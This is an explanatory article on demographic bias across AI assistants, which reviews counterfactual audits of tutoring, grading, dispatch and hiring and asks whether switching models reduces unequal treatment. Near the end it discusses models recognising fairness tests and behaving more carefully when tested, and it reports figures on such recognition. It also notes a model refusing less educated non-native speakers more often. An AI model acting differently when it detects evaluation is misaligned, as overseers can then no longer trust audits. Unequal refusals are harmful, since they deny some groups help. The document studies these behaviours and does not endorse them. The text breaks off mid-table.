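# Demographic bias across AI assistants: whether switching models avoids unequal answers

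## What it means for two assistants to share a bias

Demographic bias in an AI assistant is a difference in what the assistant gives to people of different groups who ask for the same thing. A low-income student may get a plainer explanation than a high-income student, or a non-native speaker of English may get a refusal where a native speaker gets an answer. Researchers call such a gap a disparity, and they have looked for disparities in models from most of the large providers. An assistant consists of a trained model plus standing instructions, a memory and filters, but most audits test the model without these additions. Someone who gets worse answers from one assistant can try another. Whether that helps depends on how far the assistants share the bias, and people mean several different things by "share".

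### One question, two assistants

Suppose a student needs help finding the phase angle between current and voltage in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor in series on an alternating supply. The student asks Assistant A in two separate conversations, mentioning a high-income family in one and a low-income family in the other, and then does the same with Assistant B. The figures below are invented, and each is the US school grade at which a readability formula places the explanation.

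| | "High-income family" | "Low-income family" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Assistant B | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Assistant B writes more simply than A for everybody, by 2.5 grades on average, which is a difference in general style. The disparity is in the last column, where A simplifies for the low-income student three times as much as B does.

An assistant with a smaller disparity can still suit a user less well because of its style. If the low-income student moves from A to B, the disparity shrinks from 1.5 grades to 0.5, but the answer's grade level also drops from 10.5 to 8.5. That is a drawback for a student who wanted the harder explanation.

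Among real models, differences in style can be much larger than the disparities between demographic groups. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), an audit of science and mathematics explanations for Indian and American student profiles, reports average grade levels from 7.13 to 10.07 across four models. On a set of engineering-entrance problems, one of those models wrote 0.43 of a grade more simply for low-income Indian profiles than for high-income ones. Someone comparing two assistants by eye would therefore mostly notice the difference in style.

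### How an audit finds the gap

A single pair of answers proves little, because a model can word its answer to the same question differently on two tries. A counterfactual audit repeats the student's experiment many times. The auditor collects a set of requests, makes copies of each that differ only in the demographic cue, sends every copy to the model under the same settings, and scores the replies. The auditor then subtracts one score from the other within each pair, which cancels out the difficulty of the request, and averages the differences. A statistical test shows whether the average is larger than chance variation would produce. The audit is called counterfactual because it estimates what answer the same person would have received if they had belonged to a different group.

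*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to whole tutoring conversations. Each of five tutor models teaches the same simulated student the same question under nine descriptions of the student, such as immigrant or native-born. In the main condition, only the tutor receives the description, so the simulated student cannot change its behavior to fit it.

The cue can be explicit, meaning it states the user's identity directly, or implicit, meaning a model might infer identity from it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used both kinds on the same medical, legal and salary questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Their explicit version adds a memory note that the user is a Black male. The implicit versions give the user's name as Tyrone, rewrite the question in African American Vernacular English,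 or put an earlier conversation with a real user before the question. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler approach, using matched dialogues that differ only in hints such as food and hobbies.

These cues differ greatly in strength. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, two of the three picked up the explicit statement more than 99 per cent of the time, but all three guessed "Black" from the earlier conversations less than 2 per cent of the time. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared answers across 24 combinations of task and attribute. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, and a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions) did so in one.

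Explicit cues change only the demographic information but are rather artificial, since few people state their income before asking about capacitors. Implicit cues are closer to ordinary use but introduce confounds. Dialect, for example, changes the wording of the question and lowers its reading level, so a plainer reply might be a response to the simpler wording rather than to the user's demographic group.

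The main audits of explanation level use explicit demographic cues and prompts that invite tailoring. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tell the model to act as a teacher and fit its explanation to its own estimate of the student's abilities. The prompt describes the student only with a label such as "low-income", so the model can hardly follow the instruction without guessing from the label. The results show what the model guesses, but they are weaker evidence of how often an assistant would make that guess unprompted.

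### What auditors have counted as quality

Reading level is the easiest property to score, because a formula does it. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level uses two ratios:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores at grade 11.1. Splitting every sentence in half without changing the words lowers the score to 7.2, although the physics is the same. The Gunning Fog index combines sentence length with the share of words that have three or more syllables, and the Coleman-Liau index counts letters instead of syllables. Weissburg and colleagues found correlations above 0.96 among the three measures on their data, so they averaged them for each explanation. Averaging again over all the topics or problems gives the Mean Grade Level (MGL) of one model for one kind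 of student.

When Weissburg and colleagues asked for explanations for a child, a teenager, a college student and an expert, the levels came out near 7, 10, 13 and 20, so the scale does reflect the intended audience. It is less suited to worked mathematics, where a difficult step may be a short line of symbols.

Other audits measure whether the assistant answers at all and whether its answer is right. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users than for a user with no biography. Claude Opus also refused less educated non-native speakers almost 11 per cent of the time, against 3.61 per cent with no biography, while GPT-4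 hardly refused anyone and Llama 3 refused about 2 per cent either way. Although these models are old, the experiment still shows that assistants can share a bias on one measure and not on another, since all three were biased in accuracy but only Claude Opus was biased in refusals.

Tone is harder to score and can mislead. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on 600 school essays and varied only the description of the writer. Comments for students described by race, language background or disability often carried more praise and less substantive criticism. An auditor who scored friendliness would have rated those comments higher, even though they gave students less help with a second draft.

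Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring what a teacher would call quality. They score whether the tutor spots the mistake, withholds the answer, breaks the problem into steps, offers a next step the student can act on, and corrects the student without discouraging or falsely reassuring them. They also count turns and words but don't treat higher counts as better, because a long reply isn't necessarily thorough.

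An assistant can also change its justification while giving the same answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a clinical audit, adding a demographic description changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, and sometimes the explanation changed when the answer did not. An audit that recorded only answers would have missed those changes in explanation.

### Whether a simpler explanation is a worse one

A simpler answer is often better. Plain sentences help most readers, and a student who learned physics in Hindi may welcome simpler English. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this about such students, but make no claim about which level teaches best. Weissburg and colleagues argue from education research that students learn best at a particular level of difficulty, so answers that are too hard or too easy both do harm. Neither group measured learning, so a gap in MGL is evidence of different treatment, but a claim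 of harm needs a separate argument.

There is a good argument in at least two situations, one of which is when the simplification removes content along with long words. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the circuit problem above, both by the model Qwen 2.5. The version for a high-income student at an elite college scores 18.66, and the version for a disabled, low-income, rural student scores 8.42. (The profiles also differ in several other respects, so the pair doesn't isolate any single cue.) Under the same length cap, the plainer version uses its space on definitions and breaks off early in the calculation, while the other reaches the angle. But the more complex version, though ten grades higher, makes the same physics mistake as the plainer one. Both find the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, but the two voltages peak at different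 moments, and the right figure is about 173.

The other situation is where the model has no evidence of need. Unlike a student who asks for a simpler version, a student who gets one because of a label hasn't chosen it and, seeing only one text, has no way of knowing that a fuller one was available. The simpler text will happen to suit some of these students, but the rest lose something they could have used, and the loss falls on one group more than another. The objection is to unequal treatment, so it holds even if the average low-income student learns slightly more from the plainer text. It doesn't justify treating every gap in grade level as a gap in quality.

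### Measuring the size of a gap

Auditors often compare gaps across models and scoring scales using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Gupta and colleagues report a d of 0.21 for the 0.43-grade income gap mentioned earlier (averages of 11.11 and 10.68), which implies a standard deviation of about two grades. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-income explanation will be harder than a randomly chosen low-income one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

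Dividing by the spread can make two assistants look equally biased when their gaps differ in size. Suppose that Assistant A's explanations vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3 grades, and Assistant B's vary little, with a standard deviation of 1 grade. A's gap of 1.5 grades and B's gap of 0.5 grades then both give a d of 0.5, but A's gap is three times as large in grades, which is the difference a student experiences when reading.

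### Three strengths of "the same bias"

The weakest claim is that two assistants lean in the same direction, as Assistants A and B do when both write more simply for the low-income student. Some measures cannot establish even this. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance in India, reports the size of the percentage gap between matched answers but not which answer is higher, so two models could each average 12 per cent while favouring opposite groups. The audit therefore adds a separate statistic for whether the same groups consistently come out higher across prompts.

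A stronger claim is that the gaps are also the same size. If they are, a low-income student who switches assistants stays just as far behind a high-income student using the same assistant. If the gaps only share a direction, as with A and B, switching narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Neither claim determines what happens to a particular person. Suppose 100 low-income students each ask both assistants a question, and each assistant gives 20 of them an explanation with too little detail to use. If both assistants fail the same 20 students, switching helps none of them. If the failures are independent, both assistants fail only about four students, and the other 16 or so whom A failed get a usable explanation from B. The failure rates are the same in both cases, and so is any comparison with high-income students. Only agreement about individuals, where both assistants fail the same people,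 rules out the possibility that switching helps a given person. An audit that publishes only group averages can establish the direction and magnitude of a bias, but not how much the failures overlap.

Researchers disagree on whether assistants share a bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the agreement of four models that they do, and that switching gives affected students no meaningful way to escape it. Others hold that assistants differ enough for the choice to matter. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest of their five tutors was the most consistent across groups, while the other four had wide gaps. It is also possible that the answer depends on the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical-triage requests to five models and concluded that verdicts reflect how an audit is built more than demographic bias.

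## The view that assistants differ enough for the choice to matter

Even if every assistant is biased, it's worth choosing one carefully if the gaps between groups are much smaller in some assistants than in others, or fall on different groups, and people can find out which before they choose. Gupta and colleagues reject this view, citing four models that agreed, and Weissburg and colleagues judged the bias to be similar in all the frontier models (the most capable at the time) they tested. Both studies mainly examined the level of explanations. Researchers who measured other properties have found wide differences between models.

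### Five tutors and one simulated student

The most detailed comparison is EduFair-Bench, Zhao and colleagues' audit of tutoring conversations. Two of its five tutors are small general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The third, TutorRL-7B, is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further to teach. The other two are DeepSeek-R1-70B, a larger model trained to reason before it answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Four of the tutors taught 907 mathematics, 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions, while GPT-5-mini taught a 30 per cent sample to save money.

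The simulated student is Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to play an unmotivated 8th or 9th grader who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. Each of the nine descriptions gives the tutor one fact from one of four categories: female or male, native-born or immigrant, a first language of English or something else, and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The conversation ends when the tutor reveals or confirms the answer, or after ten turns. Another model marks every tutor turn on five teaching behaviours, such as spotting the mistake. Three education researchers also marked 180 of the turns, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 for step-by-step guidance to 1.00 for tone.

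Each question gives a pair of conversations that differ only in the label, and so a difference in score. Zhao and colleagues rank these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks on each side. W⁺ is the total for pairs in which the first group did better and W⁻ the total for pairs in which the second did. The rank-biserial correlation is then

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) ÷ (W⁺ + W⁻)

Suppose four questions give differences of +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so W⁺ is 8, W⁻ is 2 and r is 0.6. An r of zero means the two sides balance. Zhao and colleagues call a gap practically meaningful from an r of 0.10, where 55 per cent of the rank total lies on one side and 45 per cent on the other. The standard Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the same sums to check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce.

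Pairs with no difference add nothing to either sum. A tutor that treated two groups identically on most questions and unequally on a few could therefore have a large r, so a student can't tell from r alone how often the treatment will differ.

Zhao and colleagues average the size of r over the five behaviours, which gives each tutor twelve values, one for every combination of subject and demographic dimension. Llama reaches 0.10 in one of the twelve, first language in chemistry (0.102). Qwen reaches it in seven, TutorRL and DeepSeek in six each, and GPT-5-mini in five. Zhao and colleagues call Llama the smallest of the five, but it has 8 billion parameters and two of the others have 7 billion. Their broader point that the more capable tutors were not fairer still holds.

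Averaging each tutor's values over the three subjects shows how the gaps are distributed. The last column comes from a separate condition in which the tutor received only the student's name.

| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
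| TutorRL-7B | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.108 |

DeepSeek has the smallest gender gap of the five and the largest gaps for first language and immigration, so a girl whose first language is English and a boy who has just immigrated would have reason to choose different tutors.

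Because the measure averages absolute values of r, random variation between conversations would keep it above zero even if a tutor treated two groups exactly alike. The average would be about 0.04 over 500 questions and 0.075 over 150, and higher if many pairs tied. GPT-5-mini taught only 150 questions in each science, so part of its apparent bias there probably comes from the smaller sample. Llama, Qwen, TutorRL and DeepSeek taught the same number of questions as one another, which makes the contrast between one cell and seven more trustworthy.

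Something is wrong with the published confidence intervals, so they can't be used to settle which gaps are real. Llama's result on 907 mathematics questions and GPT-5-mini's on 272 both have an r of 0.011 and an interval from −0.093 to 0.116. GPT-5-mini's interval should be nearly twice as wide as Llama's because it is based on less than a third as many questions. The sizes of r are therefore better evidence than their intervals.

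Another possible explanation for Llama's good result is that the Llama tutor was teaching a copy of itself. Zhao and colleagues used no other student model, so nobody knows whether Llama's gap would stay small with a student that writes differently. A small gap also doesn't mean good teaching, since a tutor that gives everyone the same poor help has an r of zero.

### Names, wrong labels and extra training

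Llama's advantage disappears when the prompt identifies the student only by name. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the names Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. In physics, Llama's average r reached 0.205 between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity, the highest value for any tutor in this condition. Across all subjects and name contrasts, Llama had the largest average of the five tutors and DeepSeek the smallest, nearly the reverse of their order when the prompt stated the student's background outright.

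Four names are too few to support a strong conclusion, because a quirk in how one model handles "Ji-Yoon" would look like a bias against a whole group. But the reversal still makes it harder to recommend a tutor, because a school might choose Llama for its scores on explicit labels and then connect it to a class register containing only names.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the tutor the wrong gender for the student. They told the simulated student that it was female or male, told the tutor the same or the opposite, and compared the two genders within each condition. The gap between genders was larger with the wrong label in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. Qwen's gap rose from 0.073 to 0.238 in mathematics, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.165 to 0.290 in physics. Llama's gap barely changed in mathematics, from 0.116 to 0.111, and fell slightly in physics.

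They conclude that contradictory information amplifies the bias, but the gap could also grow without any special reaction to the contradiction. When the label is right, the gap combines the tutor's reaction to the label with the simulated student's own change in behaviour on being told its gender. Swapping the label reverses the tutor's reaction but not the student's change. If these two effects usually work in opposite directions, they partly cancel when the label is right and add up when it is wrong. On either explanation, the tutors differ in how much a wrong label widens the gap, which is relevant to assistants that store guesses about their users.

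TutorRL is a copy of Qwen that was trained further with reinforcement learning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that scores well, in this case good tutoring. After this training, bias in the tone of corrections fell from 0.294 to 0.163 in physics, and bias in giving away answers fell from 0.121 to 0.045 in chemistry. Bias in recognising mistakes rose from 0.102 to 0.165 in mathematics and from 0.150 to 0.212 in physics, but fell from 0.239 to 0.126 in chemistry. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a redistribution of bias, though their discussion leaves out this last fall.

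The same numbers are more useful to a student when broken down by group. The extra training reduced the income gap in all three subjects but widened the first-language gap in all three, nearly doubling it overall. Switching from Qwen to TutorRL would therefore help a low-income student but hurt one whose first language isn't English. The two models differ almost only in the last stage of training, so an update that users never hear about can make a product fairer to one group and less fair to another.

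### Whether the tutors favour the same group

All the values so far are unsigned, so they can't show whether two tutors favour the same group. Zhao and colleagues also publish the signed values, which contain the best evidence in their audit that the tutors differ.

When the label was the student's first language, the r for recognising mistakes in physics was +0.395 for TutorRL and −0.632 for DeepSeek. The two tutors favoured opposite groups by wide margins, so a student at a disadvantage with one would have had an advantage with the other, at least in having mistakes noticed. Even if only 100 of the 500 pairs differed, chance alone would produce an r beyond about 0.23 in either direction only one time in twenty.

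The comparison between Qwen and TutorRL also changes once the signs are restored. For gender and the tone of corrections in physics, r was −0.512 for Qwen and +0.203 for TutorRL, so the gap reversed direction after training. If only the sizes are compared, the training appears to have removed more than half of the bias.

All five tutors have a signed value for 60 combinations of behaviour, subject and demographic dimension, and they lean the same way in four of them. If each tutor were equally likely to lean either way, all five would agree one time in sixteen, or in about four of the 60, so they agree no more often than chance would predict. This comparison is rough because TutorRL descends from Qwen and the behaviours overlap. One of the four is the step-by-step guidance that students from different income groups received in mathematics, though the size of that gap ranged from 0.031 for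 Llama to 0.195 for DeepSeek.

A strong bias shared by the tutors should have produced far more agreement. But random error would also produce signs that agree only by chance, and it wouldn't help anyone choose a tutor. Repeating the test would help separate real differences from random error, because a tutor with a real lean would lean the same way again. Zhao and colleagues generated only one conversation for each tutor, question and label, so they can't check this. Some tutors also lean in opposite directions in different subjects. TutorRL's r for first language and recognising mistakes is −0.248 in mathematics and +0.267 in chemistry, and it is hard to see why a model would favour native speakers in one subject and disfavour them in the other. Many of the smaller opposite leans are probably random error, though the largest are probably real.

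### Five models explaining the same decision

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) makes the most direct claim that choosing a model helps. In this audit, a prompt describes a job applicant, patient, borrower or defendant, states what was decided, and asks the model to justify the decision. A second version of the prompt changes only the person's name. Five models each answered 80 such pairs of prompts, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

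Veldanda compares the explanations on five dimensions:

- verbosity, measured by the number of words and of distinct reasons
- sentiment, or how positive the wording is
- hedging, the density of expressions such as "might" and "cannot determine"
- lexical complexity, which includes the Flesch-Kincaid grade level
- decision-linked variation, which is how much the explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision.

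The last of these is meant to detect boilerplate. If the explanation for rejecting someone reads much like the explanation for accepting the same person, it probably has little to do with the decision. Veldanda treats the measure as exploratory because it doesn't distinguish explanations that are good for everyone from explanations that are useless for everyone.

The models differed widely in how much their answers changed with the name. The length of Qwen3 32B's explanation changed by 74.0 words on average, against 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda ranked the models from 1 (largest disparity) to 5 on eight metrics and averaged the ranks. The averages were 1.38 for Qwen3, 2.38 for GPT-OSS 120B, 2.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.12 for Llama and 4.25 for GPT-4.1. The order varied by metric, and Claude,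 third overall, had the largest gap in reading level, which reached 4.95 grades in the legal cases.

Veldanda concludes from this that model selection is a "meaningful lever", and even the strongest one available to an organisation that deploys these systems. Part of the argument is that if instructions don't work, changing the model is the remaining option. Veldanda told the two worst models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in word count, sentiment, hedging or complexity.

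Veldanda also maintains that all five models have significant disparities, which would support the opposite view, that switching models doesn't help. Both conclusions are less secure than they appear because of how the audit defines a disparity. For each pair, it takes the absolute difference between the two explanations, then tests whether the typical difference is above zero. The test would therefore come out significant for any model whose wording changes at all when a name changes. The tests also pool the five models, so they provide little evidence about any one of them.

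The effect sizes have the same defect. Veldanda reports a Cohen's d from 0.457 for word count to 0.856 for grade level, and calls the upper end large. But this d is the average absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of the absolute differences, and for bell-shaped random noise with no bias that ratio is about 1.32. A control using pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much explanations vary for reasons unrelated to demographics.

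Signed differences are a better guide, and only 4 of the 25 that Veldanda tests are significant. Explanations about women were on average 17.3 words longer than those about men and gave more reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave fewer reasons than those about Christians and scored about half a grade higher. For race, none of the five measures tested showed a significant signed difference. These figures also pool the five models, so it is unknown whether the models differ in the same direction.

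The ranking therefore measures how unstable each model's explanations are when a name changes. Some of that instability may be bias, and some may have a technical cause. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda deleted this reasoning before scoring. Every reply had a cap of 512 tokens (word fragments). If the cap included the reasoning, long reasoning would leave room for only a few words of explanation, which is the pattern that put Qwen3 in last place. Instability is still a reason to avoid a model, because an applicant who gets nine words instead of four paragraphs is worse off whatever the cause. But changing models wouldn't necessarily help the members of any particular group.

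### One product, one marked test

The company that makes an AI tutor, rather than the student, often chooses the model behind it. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) evaluated a single tutor on several underlying models. This is the right design for the company's decision because the product's own instructions and filters stay the same, so a difference between two versions can be attributed to the model. An audit of bare models can't show whether a product's instructions would shrink or enlarge the differences between them.

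*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026), a study of mathematics grading presented at an education conference in Los Angeles, shows how much one or two models can contribute to what looks like a general bias. Eight models graded two versions of a pupil's homework, 30 times each. The arithmetic was the same, but one version mentioned organic quinoa from Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned rice from Dollar General, a pickup truck and a quinceañera. Both versions had four of six answers right and should have received 67 per cent.

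The 480 grades averaged 1.41 points higher for the richer pupil, a statistically significant gap. *GenAI and Equity*, a slide presentation by Warr that uses the same homework, gives the two averages as 97.23 and 95.82. But the gap came from only two of the eight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the poorer pupil 10.17 points lower and GPT-4 Turbo 2.13 points lower. GPT-4o mini marked the poorer pupil one point higher, a difference within chance, and the other five models showed no difference at all.

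The five models treated the pupils equally only because they gave both full marks every time, although a third of the answers were wrong. This makes the result weaker evidence for choosing an assistant carefully than it first appears. If a teacher switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash to one of the five, the poorer pupil would get a fairer mark but no help with the two mistakes. The test couldn't show whether these models would favour the richer pupil if they graded properly.

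The study used only one piece of homework, in two versions. Gemini's gap was stable across thirty repetitions for that homework, but it is unclear whether another set of problems would have produced it. The models are also old. Still, the study shows how averages can mislead, because the average of 1.41 points for "AI grading" describes none of the eight models well.

### Rankings that change with the group

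Even if the differences between models are real and stable, the audit with the most models suggests that a single ranking by fairness wouldn't be enough to guide a user's choice. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models sort emergency calls into five levels of priority. The models didn't have to explain anything to a user, so the results are evidence about how far models agree, not about the quality of their answers.

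Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin Chinese. In the religion pairs, only one version mentions Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the race pairs, only one version describes the suspect as a Black man. In the gender pairs, the caller, victim or suspect is a woman in one version and a man in the other. Each model classified the priority of each version 30 times in each language. The bias in a pair is the difference between the two versions' average priorities, so a value of 1 means the cue moved the call by one full priority level on average.

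The overall average absolute bias ranged from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2, which is about eight times as high. The models rank differently within each category.

| Model | Religion | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
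| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

Claude was more sensitive than DeepSeek to religion but much less sensitive to race. UI-TARS, a small model from ByteDance, matched the least biased model in the table on gender and the most biased on race. Mistral Large had one of the lowest overall scores, 0.078, but it scored 0.203 on religion, which accounted for nearly all its bias. Its overall score would therefore have misled a Muslim who used it to choose an assistant.

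Llama 4 Maverick is the exception that would support this view, with a low score in every category. It seems to be the kind of model a careful user would choose, but 15 scenarios are a narrow basis for calling a model fair, and a low score on them doesn't show how the model explains physics.

The models agreed in some scenarios, as the shared-bias view would predict. When a man left a bag in a subway station, a Muslim cue raised the priority in nine of the eleven models in English and eight in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home, no model in either language gave a female caller lower priority than a male one. When the caller described the follower as a Black man, seven models lowered the priority in English, contrary to the usual stereotype, and one raised it. But when a man with a backpack loitered near a monument, a few models accounted for nearly all the effect. Claude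 lowered the priority of the Muslim version by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, while most of the others hardly changed it.

The models barely differed in six scenarios, which described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. All the models gave these calls the same high priority whoever was involved. The average bias was 0.015 in those six scenarios and 0.207 in the other nine, where the right priority was unclear from the call. One model can be less biased than another only in cases that leave room for judgment. Most tutoring leaves such room, since there is rarely a single correct way to explain something.

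### If no assistant is best for everyone

Defenders of the shared-bias view reply that a smaller disparity is still a disparity. This is fair if the claim is that switching can't eliminate bias, since the only models with no measurable gap in these audits were the graders that gave everybody full marks. But a person deciding between two assistants doesn't need a perfect one, and a gap one-eighth the size is worth having if it is real. Veldanda's finding of disparities in all five models also doesn't support the reply, because only a model that wrote practically the same text for every name could have passed that test.

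A more damaging objection is that the smaller gap may not last. Llama scored low in EduFair-Bench when the prompt stated the student's background, but not when it gave a name. Providers also replace their models frequently, so Guey and colleagues expect their method to last longer than their rankings.

If the rankings hold for a while but differ by group, a person can still use them by looking up the group that matters to them, though this is difficult because people belong to several groups at once. Going by the immigration scores, an immigrant student would choose TutorRL, which has the smallest gap of the five tutors. But many immigrants also grew up speaking another language, and TutorRL has the second-largest gap for first language. Zhao and colleagues tested one label at a time, so this student can't use their scores to predict the combined effect of both labels.

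A school has a different problem, because it usually buys one tutor for everyone. DeepSeek would keep the gender gap small but disadvantage students with another first language. TutorRL would disadvantage immigrants less but still leave students with another first language behind. The school could avoid choosing between groups by picking the tutor whose largest gap is smallest. With explicit labels, that is Llama, whose largest average gap is 0.079. With names alone, Llama has the largest average gap of the five, so the school has to know what information about each student its software will send to the tutor before it can apply this rule.

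## The view that the result depends on how the test is built

Llama had the smallest gaps of the five tutors when the prompt labelled the student and the largest when it gave only a name. If changing the cue can reorder the models, an auditor's choice of cue, question or answer format might also determine whether the models seem to agree. On this view, a single test can't establish that models share a bias or that they differ, because another version of the test might give a different result.

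### How a test can create agreement or difference

A test can make models agree by including the answer in the prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave four models six emergency cases and varied only the patient's race and sex. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two models returned that number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 per cent of replies. All four looked fair mainly because they were copying the rating, which Young and Matthews removed before the main experiment.

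In the main experiment, a single name may have caused an apparent difference between models. When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for White men. The experiment used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups averaged 0.133 points above Baker but only 0.010 above Walsh. If Baker had been the only White man, the results would have suggested a bias specific to Gemma.

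Vohra and Ravikiran came close to reporting a bias that their own schedule had created. In one part of their audit, the schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker job applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. Under a reworded instruction, Black applicants seemed to score about a third of a standard deviation lower, but the penalty disappeared when the comparison used the same applications for both groups. Any model able to tell a strong application from a weak one would have shown the same apparent penalty, so models from five companies could all have appeared to share this bias when none of them had it.

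### 40,726 requests and no surviving difference

The main experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of a question changes the bias a model shows. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that reversal were general, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model just by choosing different formats.

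Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 fictitious profiles in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage) with 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra) rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with White applicants, and women with men. These four comparisons, repeated across the three domains and three formats, make 36.

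Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of comparisons, because a few of the 36 would look significant by chance. None was significant after the correction. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage Lukk had found. The five models hardly differed, with an estimated spread between them of 0.02 standard deviations for this rating gap and zero for the matching gap in rankings.

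A null result means little unless the test could have detected a disparity, so they also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see how much of each the analysis would recover. It estimated the disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and the disparity of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

They then ran equivalence tests, which check whether a gap is smaller than a chosen limit, using Lukk's published gaps as the limits. In hiring, the tests ruled out both a rating advantage and a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's. In the lending and triage rankings, a penalty of that size could have gone unnoticed.

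The order of the applications had a larger estimated effect than any demographic cue. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap was 0.049, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two effects could be equal. Each race appeared equally often in each position, so order couldn't favour a group in this audit, but it could in one that always listed the White applicant first.

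The paper's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, overstates these results. Changing the format didn't reverse any gap. Rewording the instructions made no difference once the applications matched, and neither did having the models answer through a function call. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the five models Lukk's original aid requests, both of his gaps were in the published direction, though neither was clearly different from zero. They suggest that something they can't identify in the aid materials produced Lukk's result. If so, a bias found with one set of materials may not appear with another, even when the format stays the same.

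### When a model recognises the test

Models might also look alike because they detect that they are being tested. Providers train models to handle race and gender carefully. If several models detect a fairness test and answer with extra care, they will all treat the groups equally during the audit, even if they have quite different biases in ordinary use. If only some detect the test, those will look fairer than the rest, and the audit will show a difference between models that users may never see.

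To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. One version of the question listed possible purposes, including a fairness test, and the other let the model answer in its own words. Each row of the table describes four applications that the models had ranked.

| Set of applications | "Fairness test", chosen from a list | "Fairness test", in own words | All four tied |
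|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different quality, names of four races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different quality, names of one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

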